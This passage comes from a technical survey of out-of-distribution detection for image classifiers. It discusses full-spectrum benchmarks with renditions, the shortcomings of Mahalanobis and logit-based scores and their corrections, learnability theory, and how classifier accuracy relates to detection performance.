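| Softmax confidence | 79.8 | 48.0 | 76.1 |
| Largest logit | 80.5 | 40.4 | 68.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 38.9 | 66.4 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 35.9 | 67.1 |
| ASH | 79.5 | 46.2 | 71.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 37.8 | 58.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3 | 36.9 | 52.7 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 35.0 | 47.9 |

Softmax confidence looks useless if the detector should accept every rendition, as in full-spectrum detection, but reasonably good if it should accept only those the classifier gets right, as in failure detection. The results differ because misclassified renditions tend to get low scores, which count against the detector in the first case and in its favour in the second. As a rough estimate, if the networks classify 36% of the renditions correctly, as the ResNet-50 of Hendrycks and colleagues did, and those renditions outscore unknown classes 76% of the time, the misclassified ones must do so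 only about 32% of the time for the overall figure to be 48%.

When the detector should accept all renditions, every score in the table is below 50%, so it is more likely to accept a random photograph of an unknown class than a random rendition of a known one. The newer scores do worse than softmax confidence. They also do worse at failure detection, which agrees with earlier studies cited by Yang et al.

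The definition also matters for ordinary photographs, where the largest logit was slightly better than softmax confidence at finding unknown classes (80.5% against 79.8%) but worse at failure detection (84.1% against 86.9%). The two scores ranked the unknown images almost identically. The largest logit's small lead came from giving higher scores to photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, which makes those errors harder to detect.

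### Full-spectrum results on digits, objects and X-rays

Yang, Zhou and Liu built three full-spectrum benchmarks in 2022, none of which uses renditions. In the simplest benchmark, a small network learns to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. At test time, the detector must also accept digits from scanned mail and SVHN house numbers, and reject images such as the printed letters in notMNIST.

With only MNIST digits as in-distribution (ID) images, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 88.8% on the letters. Adding the other digits to the ID set lowered it to 32.5%. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two groups of digits, weighted by group size. The added digits make up 78% of the ID images, so they must have received higher confidence than the letters only about 17% of the time.

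Much of this detector's success on the ordinary test may have come from style. Yang, Zhou and Liu computed a score from the average and spread of each channel in the network's first layer, which reflect an image's general look but little of its content. With only MNIST as ID, this score separated digits from letters with an AUROC of 99.8%, better than softmax confidence. A detector that cannot tell a digit from a letter could therefore get a nearly perfect result on this test.

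In another of their benchmarks, a network learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source. The detector must accept chest X-rays from two other sources and reject images such as CT scans. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 11.3% on the CT scans, which means that it was higher for the CT scan in nearly nine out of ten pairs of a CT scan and an X-ray. The drop was smaller for CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence still reached an AUROC of 70.2% on CIFAR-100 when the in-distribution images included corrupted CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes.

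### What happens in OpenOOD when renditions join the ID side

Zhang and colleagues added full-spectrum tracks to OpenOOD for ImageNet-1k and for ImageNet-200, which has the same 200 classes as ImageNet-Renditions. The OOD sets stay the same, but three groups of images join the 45,000 ID photographs in the ImageNet-1k track:

- all 30,000 images from ImageNet-Renditions;
- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which are ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions;
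- 10,000 images from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs that follows ImageNet's original procedure.

The AUROC of softmax confidence with a ResNet-50 fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near-OOD sets, and most other methods lost more than ten points. The same weighted average gives an AUROC of about 47% for the added images alone, close to the 48% that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found for renditions with other unknown classes. The AUROC for the renditions may be even lower than 47%, since the added images include ImageNet-V2 photographs, which look much like the originals.

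The size of the drop depends on the proportion of shifted images in the benchmark. Renditions make up 32% of the ID images in the ImageNet-1k track and roughly 70% in the ImageNet-200 track. In the ImageNet-200 track, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell by 29 points, from 83.3% to 54.4%, although its AUROC for the added images alone was again about 47%. The larger drop therefore doesn't mean that the ImageNet-200 detector was more sensitive to style.

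Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors are likely to flag style-shifted images of known classes, and they consider this a fault. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% on the photographs to 54.4% on the combined set. This implies that it labelled only about 35% of the added images correctly. Many of the rejections that lower the full-spectrum score would therefore prevent a wrong answer.

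### Do detectors respond more to style than to class?

Renditions might be easy to flag simply because they are further from ImageNet than the images in ImageNet-OOD. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested this by measuring each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet-1k image, using features from a network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They then divided ImageNet-Renditions and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, grouping images with similar distances.

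At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged renditions more readily than unknown classes. To test this, Yang and his co-authors fitted a line relating distance to AUROC for each dataset and compared the intercepts. The intercepts' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for any of these three scores. Softmax confidence depended less on distance.

This is good evidence that these scores are especially sensitive to style, but it has two weaknesses. An intercept describes images at distance zero, so it summarises the gap well only if the two lines have similar slopes. The analysis also combines renditions that the classifier labels correctly with ones it mislabels, and it is reasonable for a detector to flag the mislabelled ones.

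One of their examples avoids the second problem. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an ostrich correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and with 98% confidence after the researchers zoomed in. By softmax confidence, the zoomed photograph scored higher than 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images, down from 99% before the zoom. By energy it scored higher than only 84%, and by ViM and ReAct only about 61%. This single photograph illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

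Yang and his colleagues also tested detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about any class, so every AUROC should be close to 50%. The AUROC was close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors flagged blurred photographs as OOD and tended to score noisy photographs and renditions as more in-distribution than ordinary photographs. Style can evidently affect a score without any learning. With trained networks, however, renditions tend to score as less in-distribution, so this experiment doesn't explain why those networks reject drawings.

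### Why a drawing and an unknown object get similar scores

A classifier learns to associate certain colours and textures with strawberries. A pencil drawing of a strawberry lacks most of these, so the features for "strawberry" respond weakly and the logit is lower than for a photograph. An unknown fruit may also produce a weak response because it has only some of the right features. The detector reduces each image to one number, so it cannot use a low number to distinguish the drawing from the unknown fruit. Hsu and colleagues accept this limitation when they use one variable for both kinds of shift.

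Softmax confidence and the energy score can differ when a classifier's logits are low overall. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a cartoon dog, a known class, the logits 4, 2 and 1, and a leopard, an unknown class, the logits 4.5, 3 and 1. Softmax confidence is 84% for the cartoon and 80% for the leopard, so it correctly ranks the cartoon higher. Their energy scores are 4.17 and 4.73, which wrongly ranks the leopard higher. The cartoon's lower logits reduce its energy score but not its softmax confidence, which depends only on the gaps between logits, and its top class is further ahead of the others. The ostrich's energy rank likewise fell much further than its softmax rank.

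Distance-based scores have a similar problem. A drawing's features may lie far from those of all the training photographs, even if the nearest photographs show the right class. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure that distance regardless of its cause.

### Attempts to separate class from style

Yang, Zhou and Liu tried to subtract the effect of style. Their score, SEM, assumes that the probability of an image's features is the product of a part that depends on class and a part that depends on style. Taking logarithms and subtracting the style part leaves the class part:

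SEM = log p(features) − log p(style)

They estimate the first term from the network's last layer and the second from the averages and spreads in its first layer. Suppose a house-number digit has a log-probability of −12 for its features and −9 for its style, and a printed letter has −8 and −1. The letter looks more familiar based on features alone. Subtracting the style term gives the digit a score of −3 and the letter −7, so the digit ranks higher.

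On notMNIST, SEM reached a full-spectrum AUROC of 96.7%, compared with 32.5% for softmax confidence. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, from 70.2% to 74.7%. The subtraction also raises the score of any strange-looking image, including those that a detector should reject. With only MNIST as ID, SEM's AUROC on a set of texture photographs was 77.3%, compared with 99.3% for softmax confidence. SEM also assumes that class and style are independent, which may not suit ImageNet, where many classes have typical colours and backgrounds.

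Zhang and colleagues had some success with better training. AugMix, one of the methods that improved accuracy on renditions, raised the full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence from 60.8% to 63.1%. The AUROC of SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class, rose more, from 61.2% to 69.7%, their best full-spectrum result on near-OOD images. MOS, which sorts classes into groups before classifying, had the smallest drop of the methods they tested.

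*Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon et al., 2024) introduces SONA, a method that generates auxiliary outliers from the training photographs. SONA adds noise to a photograph, then removes the noise with an image generator. The generator moves the parts of the image that matter most to its class away from the original label and towards a new one, for instance from barn to airliner, and tries to leave the least relevant parts unchanged. The classifier then trains on both images and learns to give the altered one low confidence.

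The table compares AUROC (in percent) on near-OOD sets in the standard and full-spectrum tests. OptFS is an earlier method that reshapes a network's activations.

| Detector | ID classes | Source | Standard | Full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | ImageNet-1k | Zhang and colleagues | 76.0 | 60.8 |
| MOS | ImageNet-1k | Zhang and colleagues | 72.9 | 66.2 |
| OptFS | ImageNet-1k | Regmi | 73.9 | 52.2 |
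| AdaSCALE | ImageNet-1k | Regmi | 80.5 | 55.0 |
| Softmax confidence | ImageNet-200 | Yoon and colleagues | 83.3 | 54.4 |
| Outlier Exposure | ImageNet-200 | Yoon and colleagues | 84.8 | 56.6 |
| SONA | ImageNet-200 | Yoon and colleagues | 88.4 | 58.2 |

SONA's lead over softmax confidence shrank from 5.0 points in the standard test to 3.9 in the full-spectrum one. Its outliers teach the classifier that an image with a familiar background can show an unknown class, but the classifier doesn't learn that a known class can appear in an unfamiliar style, because none of the training images shows this.

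Regmi tested AdaSCALE in 2026 and averaged the results over eight networks. AdaSCALE beat OptFS by 6.6 points in the standard test but by only 2.9 in the full-spectrum test. In the full-spectrum test, where the ID images included styles other than ordinary photographs, AdaSCALE was only slightly better than guessing. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, because Regmi also added ImageNet-O to the near-OOD sets and a fourth shifted dataset to the ID data.

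### ImageNet-FS-X: the same styles on both sides

In OpenOOD's full-spectrum tracks, all the drawings are in-distribution (ID), so a detector that rejects drawings scores very badly. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same styles for both ID and out-of-distribution images.

ImageNet-X splits ImageNet-1k into 500 known and 500 unknown classes. It divides each group of classes with the same immediate parent in ImageNet's hierarchy between the two sides. Dalmatians, for example, are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are unknown. ImageNet-FS-X applies the same split to ImageNet-Renditions, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C. It has 14,755 renditions of known classes and 15,245 of unknown ones. About half of the images on each side come from the three shifted datasets, so a detector that responded only to style would score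 close to 50%.

Noda and colleagues tested nine detectors based on CLIP. The table gives AUROC in percent for five of them. MCM uses softmax confidence over the names of the known classes. CLIPN and NegLabel add text describing what lies outside those classes. CoOp and NegPrompt learn from 16 training images per class, and NegPrompt also learns descriptions of unknown classes. The last two columns are for a related benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, which uses pictures from wildlife cameras and satellites.

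| Detector | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Wildlife cameras | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 74.3 | 68.8 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
| NegLabel | 72.2 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| CLIPN | 77.1 | 69.8 | 61.6 | 55.9 |
| CoOp | 76.6 | 69.4 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
| NegPrompt | 81.0 | 75.1 | 57.6 | 56.3 |

All nine detectors did worse on ImageNet-FS-X than on ImageNet-X, by 3.7 to 7.3 points, but their order changed little (rank correlation 0.90). The average drop was 5.9 points for the four methods that learn from a few training images and 5.3 for the five that don't. CLIPN, one of those five, had the largest drop. These results are weak evidence for Noda and colleagues' suggestion that learning from a few training images makes detectors more dependent on the style of those images.

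The drops are moderate compared with what a strong dependence on style would produce. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 75% on pairs of images from the same half, shifted or unshifted, but always scores unshifted images above shifted ones. Half of all pairs mix the two halves, and the detector ranks exactly half of those correctly, so its overall AUROC is 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 50% = 62.5%, a drop of 12.5 points. The CLIP detectors lost about half as much or less. CLIP may be less sensitive to style because it was trained on captioned web images, which probably include many drawings.

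The combined AUROC can't show how much of the drop comes from style. A detector could treat drawings and photographs equally and still score lower because dalmatians are harder to tell from Great Pyrenees in drawings than in photographs. Comparing known and unknown classes among the renditions alone would separate these explanations. ImageNet-FS-X has the images needed for this comparison, but Noda and colleagues report only the combined AUROC.

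Wilds-FS-X uses style changes that a deployed system would meet. The wildlife images come from cameras in new locations, and the satellite images from different years. NegPrompt was the best of the nine detectors on ImageNet-FS-X but the worst on the wildlife images. On the satellite images, no detector scored above 56.4%. CLIP without further training labelled only about a fifth of the known satellite images correctly, so detectors based on it had little information about the known classes.

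## Why detectors fail on these images

Some poor benchmark results come from faults in the test sets, such as photographs that contain objects from the known classes when they should not. The remaining errors come from the detector. Either the network's features lack the information needed to separate an unknown image from the known classes, or the features contain it but the detection score doesn't use it. A team can replace the detection score without changing the network, but missing information requires different training or a different network.

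### Images with the same features

Softmax confidence, energy, and the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores depend on an image only through its feature vector. If a network maps a cat from a known class and a dog from an unknown class to the same vector, each score is the same for both images, so no threshold can separate them.

Usually only some of the images overlap in this way. The total variation distance d measures how much the distributions of ID and OOD feature vectors differ. It is the largest difference, over all regions of feature space, between the share of ID images in a region and the share of OOD images in it. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap.

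At any threshold, then, the share of ID images that a detector accepts can exceed the share of OOD images it accepts by at most d. The best possible ROC curve under this limit starts at height d, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 100%, and stays there. The area under that curve gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

For d = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 87.5%. Suppose that half of the ID images and half of the OOD images have features drawn from the same distribution, and that the rest are perfectly separable. In a quarter of random pairs of one ID and one OOD image, both images have features from that distribution, and any score orders half of those pairs wrongly, which accounts for the other 12.5%. The FPR95 is at least 45%, because a detector that accepts 95% of the ID images must accept at least 45% of the OOD ones.

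Nobody can measure d exactly for a real network. Two different photographs almost never produce the same 512 numbers, so d could technically be close to 1 even where the two groups look thoroughly mixed. The practical test is whether a rule learned from a limited number of examples can separate the two groups.

Researchers can use a probe to test whether the problem is in the network's features or in the detector's score. The probe is a small classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD feature vectors using the true labels, which no deployed detector has. The network stays fixed, and the probe is tested on images it hasn't seen. If the detector has an AUROC of 75% and the probe reaches 95%, the features contain information that the score doesn't use. If the probe also reaches only 75%, a better score is unlikely to help much.

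The few-shot experiment by Fort and colleagues in effect probed whether the transformer's features contain the information needed to separate the CIFAR pair. Its nearly perfect AUROC implies that they do, and that most of the transformer's remaining error on the pair came from the detection score. Features learned without that transformer's broad pre-training may contain much less of this information.

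### What classifier training leaves out

Training rewards a classifier for telling the known classes apart, but not for learning features that would distinguish them from anything else. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes: airplane, cat and truck. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they tested it with dogs as the unknown class, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. Fur and four legs are enough to separate a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network had not needed to learn what separates a cat from a dog.

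This can happen even when the unknown object doesn't resemble a known one. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, and the distribution of its confidence was almost the same for dogs as for real trucks. A dog looks nothing like a truck to a person, but it can still have the features the network uses to tell trucks from automobiles.

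Networks trained on ImageNet-1k learn many more features because they have to separate 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the features of two ResNets and two vision transformers, using ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist photographs as OOD images. They call each probe an "Oracle" because it has seen OOD labels, yet on the harder sets the probes still couldn't cleanly separate OOD images from in-distribution ones. Results improved only slowly with network size. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the probe's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5% short of a perfect score.

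The paper's claim that this remainder is irreducible for any feature-based method is too strong, because a linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the features. If all the known images lay inside a ring of unknown ones, for example, the probe would fail, while distance from the centre would separate the two groups perfectly. The probe's error is therefore an estimate of what the features lack, and a more flexible probe might lower it.

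The scores also fell far short in the experiment. The best of six, including energy, ViM and two versions of the Mahalanobis score, always did worse than the probe. To find out why, Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD data, and kept the number that gave the best AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten points on average and nearly closed the gap to the probe for the vision transformers. So the features did contain useful directions, but the many useless ones obscured them.

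A deployed detector can't select directions this way because it has no OOD images to select them with. The best directions for one OOD set also fail on others. For a small vision transformer, the 32 directions computed with ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it much worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

### An uncertain label and an unknown class

Logit-based scores can also be misleading when a classifier is unsure which known label to give an image that clearly belongs to the known classes. A photograph with both a desk and a keyboard has two correct ImageNet labels, so neither may get a high probability. When Li and colleagues used logit-based scores to separate ImageNet photographs with several valid labels from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%.

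A detector can miss an unknown image when the classifier is confident about it. On the "striped" class in Textures, all the logit-based scores did about as well as random guessing. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

Several common remedies don't remove this confusion. One trains several networks, or estimates a range of plausible weights for one network, and flags images on which the predictions disagree. With unlimited training data from the known classes, the plausible networks would all agree, so this method could not flag unknown objects. In a small experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that this kind of detector got worse as they added training images.

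Another remedy is to train the network with an added "other" class. The same researchers used keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

These results support the claim that training a classifier doesn't guarantee that it can detect unknown classes. Detectors built on classifiers may still be useful, since features learned for one purpose can serve another. Detectors also confuse known and unknown images partly because of how softmax confidence summarises the logits. Suppose a known image has the logits 10, 8, 0 and 0 because two similar labels both fit, while an unknown image has 6, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. Softmax confidence is 88% for the known image and 92% for the unknown one, so a detector that relies on it would rank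 the two images in the wrong order.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes LogitGap, which subtracts the average of the other logits from the largest one. The known image then correctly scores higher than the unknown one, 7.3 to 3.5. When it uses all the classes, LogitGap ranks images the same way as softmax confidence does after the logits are divided by a very large constant, as in ODIN. The refined version averages only the highest-ranked logits, because the lowest ones hardly differ between ID and OOD images and mostly add noise.

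### Why the Mahalanobis score does badly on near-OOD images

The Mahalanobis score sums an image's distance from the known classes over every direction in feature space. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined each direction separately for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. In the 120 directions where the features varied most, OOD images were clearly further from the known classes than ID images were. In the remaining directions, the average distances were about the same for both groups. Those directions contributed a large part of the total score, which hid the difference in the first 120.

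Their correction, the relative Mahalanobis score, subtracts a second distance. As before, MD_k is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the feature vector z to the mean of class k. MD₀ is the squared distance to the mean μ₀ of all the training images, with a covariance matrix Σ₀ computed without regard to class:

RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD₀(z), where MD₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

The detection score is the negative of the smallest RMD_k. In directions unrelated to class, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel out.

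Suppose there are two known classes. In one direction their means are 3 and −3, with a variance of 1 within each class, so the variance over all the images is 10. Another 100 directions are the same for both classes, and together they add about 100 to the distance for a typical image, give or take 14. A known image lies at 4 in the first direction, and its other directions add 120. An unknown image lies at 7, and its other directions add 90.

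- The ordinary squared distances to the nearest class are 1 + 120 = 121 for the known image and 16 + 90 = 106 for the unknown one, so the known image looks more unusual.
- The relative distances are 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and 16 − 4.9 = 11.1, because the 120 and the 90 cancel. The unknown image now looks more unusual.

The table gives the AUROC, in percent, that Ren and colleagues measured on the CIFAR pair. They couldn't compute softmax confidence for networks that weren't fine-tuned, because those networks have no outputs for the CIFAR classes.

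| Network | ID set | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, no pre-training | CIFAR-100 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Wide ResNet, no pre-training | CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Vision transformer, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | 71.4 | 81.8 | – |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

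The correction helped most with pre-trained networks that had not been adapted to CIFAR, which have many features irrelevant to its classes. With the Wide ResNet, it mostly repaired a defect in the detector, which ended up only about one point better than softmax confidence. With the fine-tuned transformer, it made detection slightly worse. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant features.

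The subtraction can also discard useful evidence. An image with a very strange texture may deviate strongly in a direction that all the known classes share, and the subtraction removes that deviation too. The relative score should therefore be less suited to far-OOD images, and some later results fit this. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that with a ConvNeXtV2-B network, the relative score lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 30.3% to 28.1% but raised it on Textures from 30.4% to 33.2%.

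Adjusting the covariance matrix can also reduce the weight of unhelpful directions. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) does this with ResNet-18 networks, raising average AUROC on OpenOOD's near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%. The gain suggests that much of the original error came from the score.

### Scaling the features to length one

Müller and Hein investigated why the Mahalanobis score works very well with some ImageNet classifiers and badly with others. The score assumes that the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. If they did, the vectors in a class would all have nearly the same length, because the space has about a thousand dimensions. In the networks where the score did badly, the lengths varied far more than this, both within and between classes.

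This variation affects the score directly. In SwinV2-B, one of those networks, images with short feature vectors looked in-distribution whether they were or not. Many OOD images had short vectors, so the detector accepted them. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the OOD vectors and got worse when they shortened them.

Their correction, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector φ by its length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances:

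φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖₂

Suppose one class has the mean (2, 0) and another has the mean (0, 10), and the long vectors in the second class raise the shared variance to 4 in each direction. An unknown image with the weak features (1, 1) has a squared distance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 from the first class. With two features, a typical known image has a squared distance of about 2 from its own class, so the unknown image looks very familiar. After each vector is scaled to length 1, the class means are about (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the unknown image is at (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. If the variance is then 0.01 in each direction, the unknown image's squared distance from either class is about 59, and the detector rejects it.

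The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the five OOD sets in OpenOOD's ImageNet tests. All the networks except the ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet-21k before ImageNet-1k. "Augreg" is a training recipe for data augmentation and regularization.

| Network | Accuracy | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 72.0 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 52.0 |
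| ViT-B, augreg | 84.5 | 46.5 | 25.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 |
| DeiT3-B | 86.7 | 55.9 | 39.8 | 37.9 | 32.5 |
| SwinV2-B | 87.1 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 36.9 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.6 | 36.5 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 21.0 |
| EVA02-L | 90.1 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 21.1 | 17.7 |
| Average of 44 networks | 84.4 | 52.7 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 34.9 |

Mahalanobis++ beat the ordinary Mahalanobis score with 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions used augreg, and their feature lengths already fit the Gaussian assumption. The average gain was 10.9 points on NINCO, the hand-checked set, and 7.6 points over all five sets. SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Since scaling removes information and adds none, these gains show that the problem was in the score.

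Scaling also explains why a detector that handles difficult photographs can accept a plain black image. Such images tend to produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. On Bitterwolf and colleagues' 17 kinds of synthetic test image, the ordinary Mahalanobis score failed on 10 with SwinV2-B and 14 with a CLIP transformer, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none.

A better description of the ID images doesn't always make a better detector, although Müller and Hein attribute the improvement to a better Gaussian fit. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the Mahalanobis covariance for a ResNet-50 with one that treats all directions alike. The Gaussian model then fit the ID features worse, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

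A one-dimensional case shows how this can happen. Suppose ID values average 0 and OOD values average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact ID distribution rates values near 0 as most likely to be ID and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A rule that rates lower values as more likely to be ID describes the ID data very badly, but it reaches 92.1% because the OOD values are shifted upwards. Without OOD data, nobody could know that only high values were suspicious. Müller and Hein's experiment with artificially lengthened vectors is therefore better evidence for their correction than the Gaussian fit is.

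Even Mahalanobis++ keeps only the distance to the nearest class, and *MahaVar* (2026) reports that the distances to the other classes carry further information. For example, a known image might have squared distances of 5, 60 and 70 from three classes, while an unknown one has 5, 15 and 20. The smallest distances are the same, but only the known image is much closer to one class than to the others.

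### Can a detector learn from known images alone?

Better scores have recovered some of the lost performance, but they don't show whether any method can learn to detect unknown classes without training on examples of them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this question mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They consider a family of situations, each with its own ID and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable for that family if a single training method, using only labelled ID images, approaches the best achievable error in every situation as the number of training images grows.

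"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that no method can learn the best detection rule in every possible situation. The main obstacle is overlap, which means that some kinds of image can come from either the ID or the OOD distribution. Suppose 20% of ID images and 20% of OOD images are indistinguishable from each other, and the rest are easy. If one image in ten is OOD, the best rule accepts the ambiguous images and misclassifies 2% of all images. If nine in ten are OOD, the best rule rejects them and also misclassifies 2%. Each rule would misclassify 18% in the other situation. The training images are all ID, so the method can't learn from them how common OOD images will be.

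AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD images are, but overlap is still a problem when there are several possible OOD sets. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to AUROC. If leopards overlap with some of the known cats, and pickup trucks with some of the known trucks, the best ranking against leopards puts the ambiguous cats below the ambiguous trucks. The best ranking against pickup trucks does the reverse, so no single score can produce both rankings.

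Removing the overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable in general. Fang and colleagues found that detection with neural networks is learnable across all non-overlapping situations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of CIFAR's size, so the result offers no practical assurance. For far-OOD images, where there is a minimum gap between the known and unknown images, detection is learnable under suitable conditions, and a nearest-neighbour detector can do it.

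The theorems rule out a guarantee for a whole family of situations, but not a good result on a particular benchmark such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A person sorted images from those two datasets with about 96% accuracy, so most of the images evidently contain enough information to show which dataset they came from. Some overlap exists, for instance where CIFAR-10 labels a fox as a cat. Fang and colleagues write that near-OOD tests may involve overlap, but they leave open whether near-OOD detection is feasible.

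A network can also create overlap by mapping different images to similar features, as in the cat and dog example. The theorems then apply to any detector that uses only those features, although a better network might remove the overlap. Fang and colleagues' proof for overlapping distributions also assumes that some rule could classify every ID image correctly. No rule can do this when known classes overlap with one another, and the researchers suspect that detection may be learnable in some of those cases.

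Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached somewhat more hopeful results with a weaker definition of learnability. They let the number of training images needed depend on the particular situation instead of requiring one number for the whole family. Under this definition, detection is still not always learnable when known and unknown images don't overlap. It becomes learnable if there is a minimum gap between them, or if there is no overlap and either the ID or the OOD distribution is smooth. They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have such helpful properties. A clear gap is less likely in near-OOD sets.

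### No detector is best on every dataset

No score can suit every OOD distribution, so rankings should change with the test set. In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues compared softmax confidence, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of in-distribution and OOD datasets and found none inherently better than the others. The ranking could also change when training data was limited, partly because the Mahalanobis score needs many images to estimate its covariance matrix.

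In Müller and Hein's tests, Mahalanobis++ had the lowest average error with 30 of the 44 networks, which makes it a reasonable first choice for a modern ImageNet classifier, but it was not the best on every OOD set. With SwinV2-B, its FPR95 on SSB-hard was 62.0%, compared with 47.8% for the energy score, although it did much better than energy on Textures (28.7% against 50.9%). In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that a version of the Mahalanobis score was best with six of eight classifiers on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but by small margins.

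The ranking of detectors also changes with the network. ASH had by far the worst average FPR95 over the 44 networks, at 90.7%. But with a ResNet-50 trained by SupCon, it was the best method, at 40.6%, while the ordinary Mahalanobis score accepted 95.5% of the OOD images. A researcher who tested only that network would recommend ASH, even though it fails on almost all the others.

Combining scores doesn't reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis score and softmax confidence on a common scale and added them. The sum did better than either score alone on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.

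### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

In 2021, Vaze and colleagues found a strong correlation between a classifier's accuracy on the known classes and its ability to recognise unknown ones. The correlation held for different training losses and types of network, on both ImageNet and smaller benchmarks. By improving the classifier's accuracy, they got the largest-logit score to match the best published results on several benchmarks. When they also improved the accuracy of the leading method, the two methods' results differed only slightly. The correlation probably arises because the features needed to separate similar known classes also help to separate them from similar unknown ones.

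In later tests, more accurate classifiers were better at detecting out-of-distribution images only up to a point. Li and colleagues tested 54 networks and found that, among the weaker ones, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-OOD, detection varied much more among networks with accuracy above about 75%. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which contains the "unknown" classes, had a much higher AUROC than others with almost the same accuracy.

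Müller and Hein's results show a similar effect of pre-training. The small ConvNeXtV2-T, with ImageNet-21k pre-training, classified 85.1% of images correctly and had an average FPR95 of 28.6% with Mahalanobis++. The larger ConvNeXtV2-B without that pre-training was slightly more accurate, at 85.5%, but its FPR95 was 37.5%.

Detection can get worse during training even as accuracy improves. As Ren and colleagues continued training a classifier on bacterial DNA, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The AUROC of the relative Mahalanobis score rose with accuracy, so the features were evidently still useful for detection.

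SwinV2-B and the augreg transformer are another apparent exception to the correlation, but most of the gap between them comes from the score used. SwinV2-B is more accurate (87.1% against 84.5%), but its average FPR95 is 16 points worse with the ordinary Mahalanobis score. With each network's better version of the score, it is only one point worse (26.7% against 25.7%).
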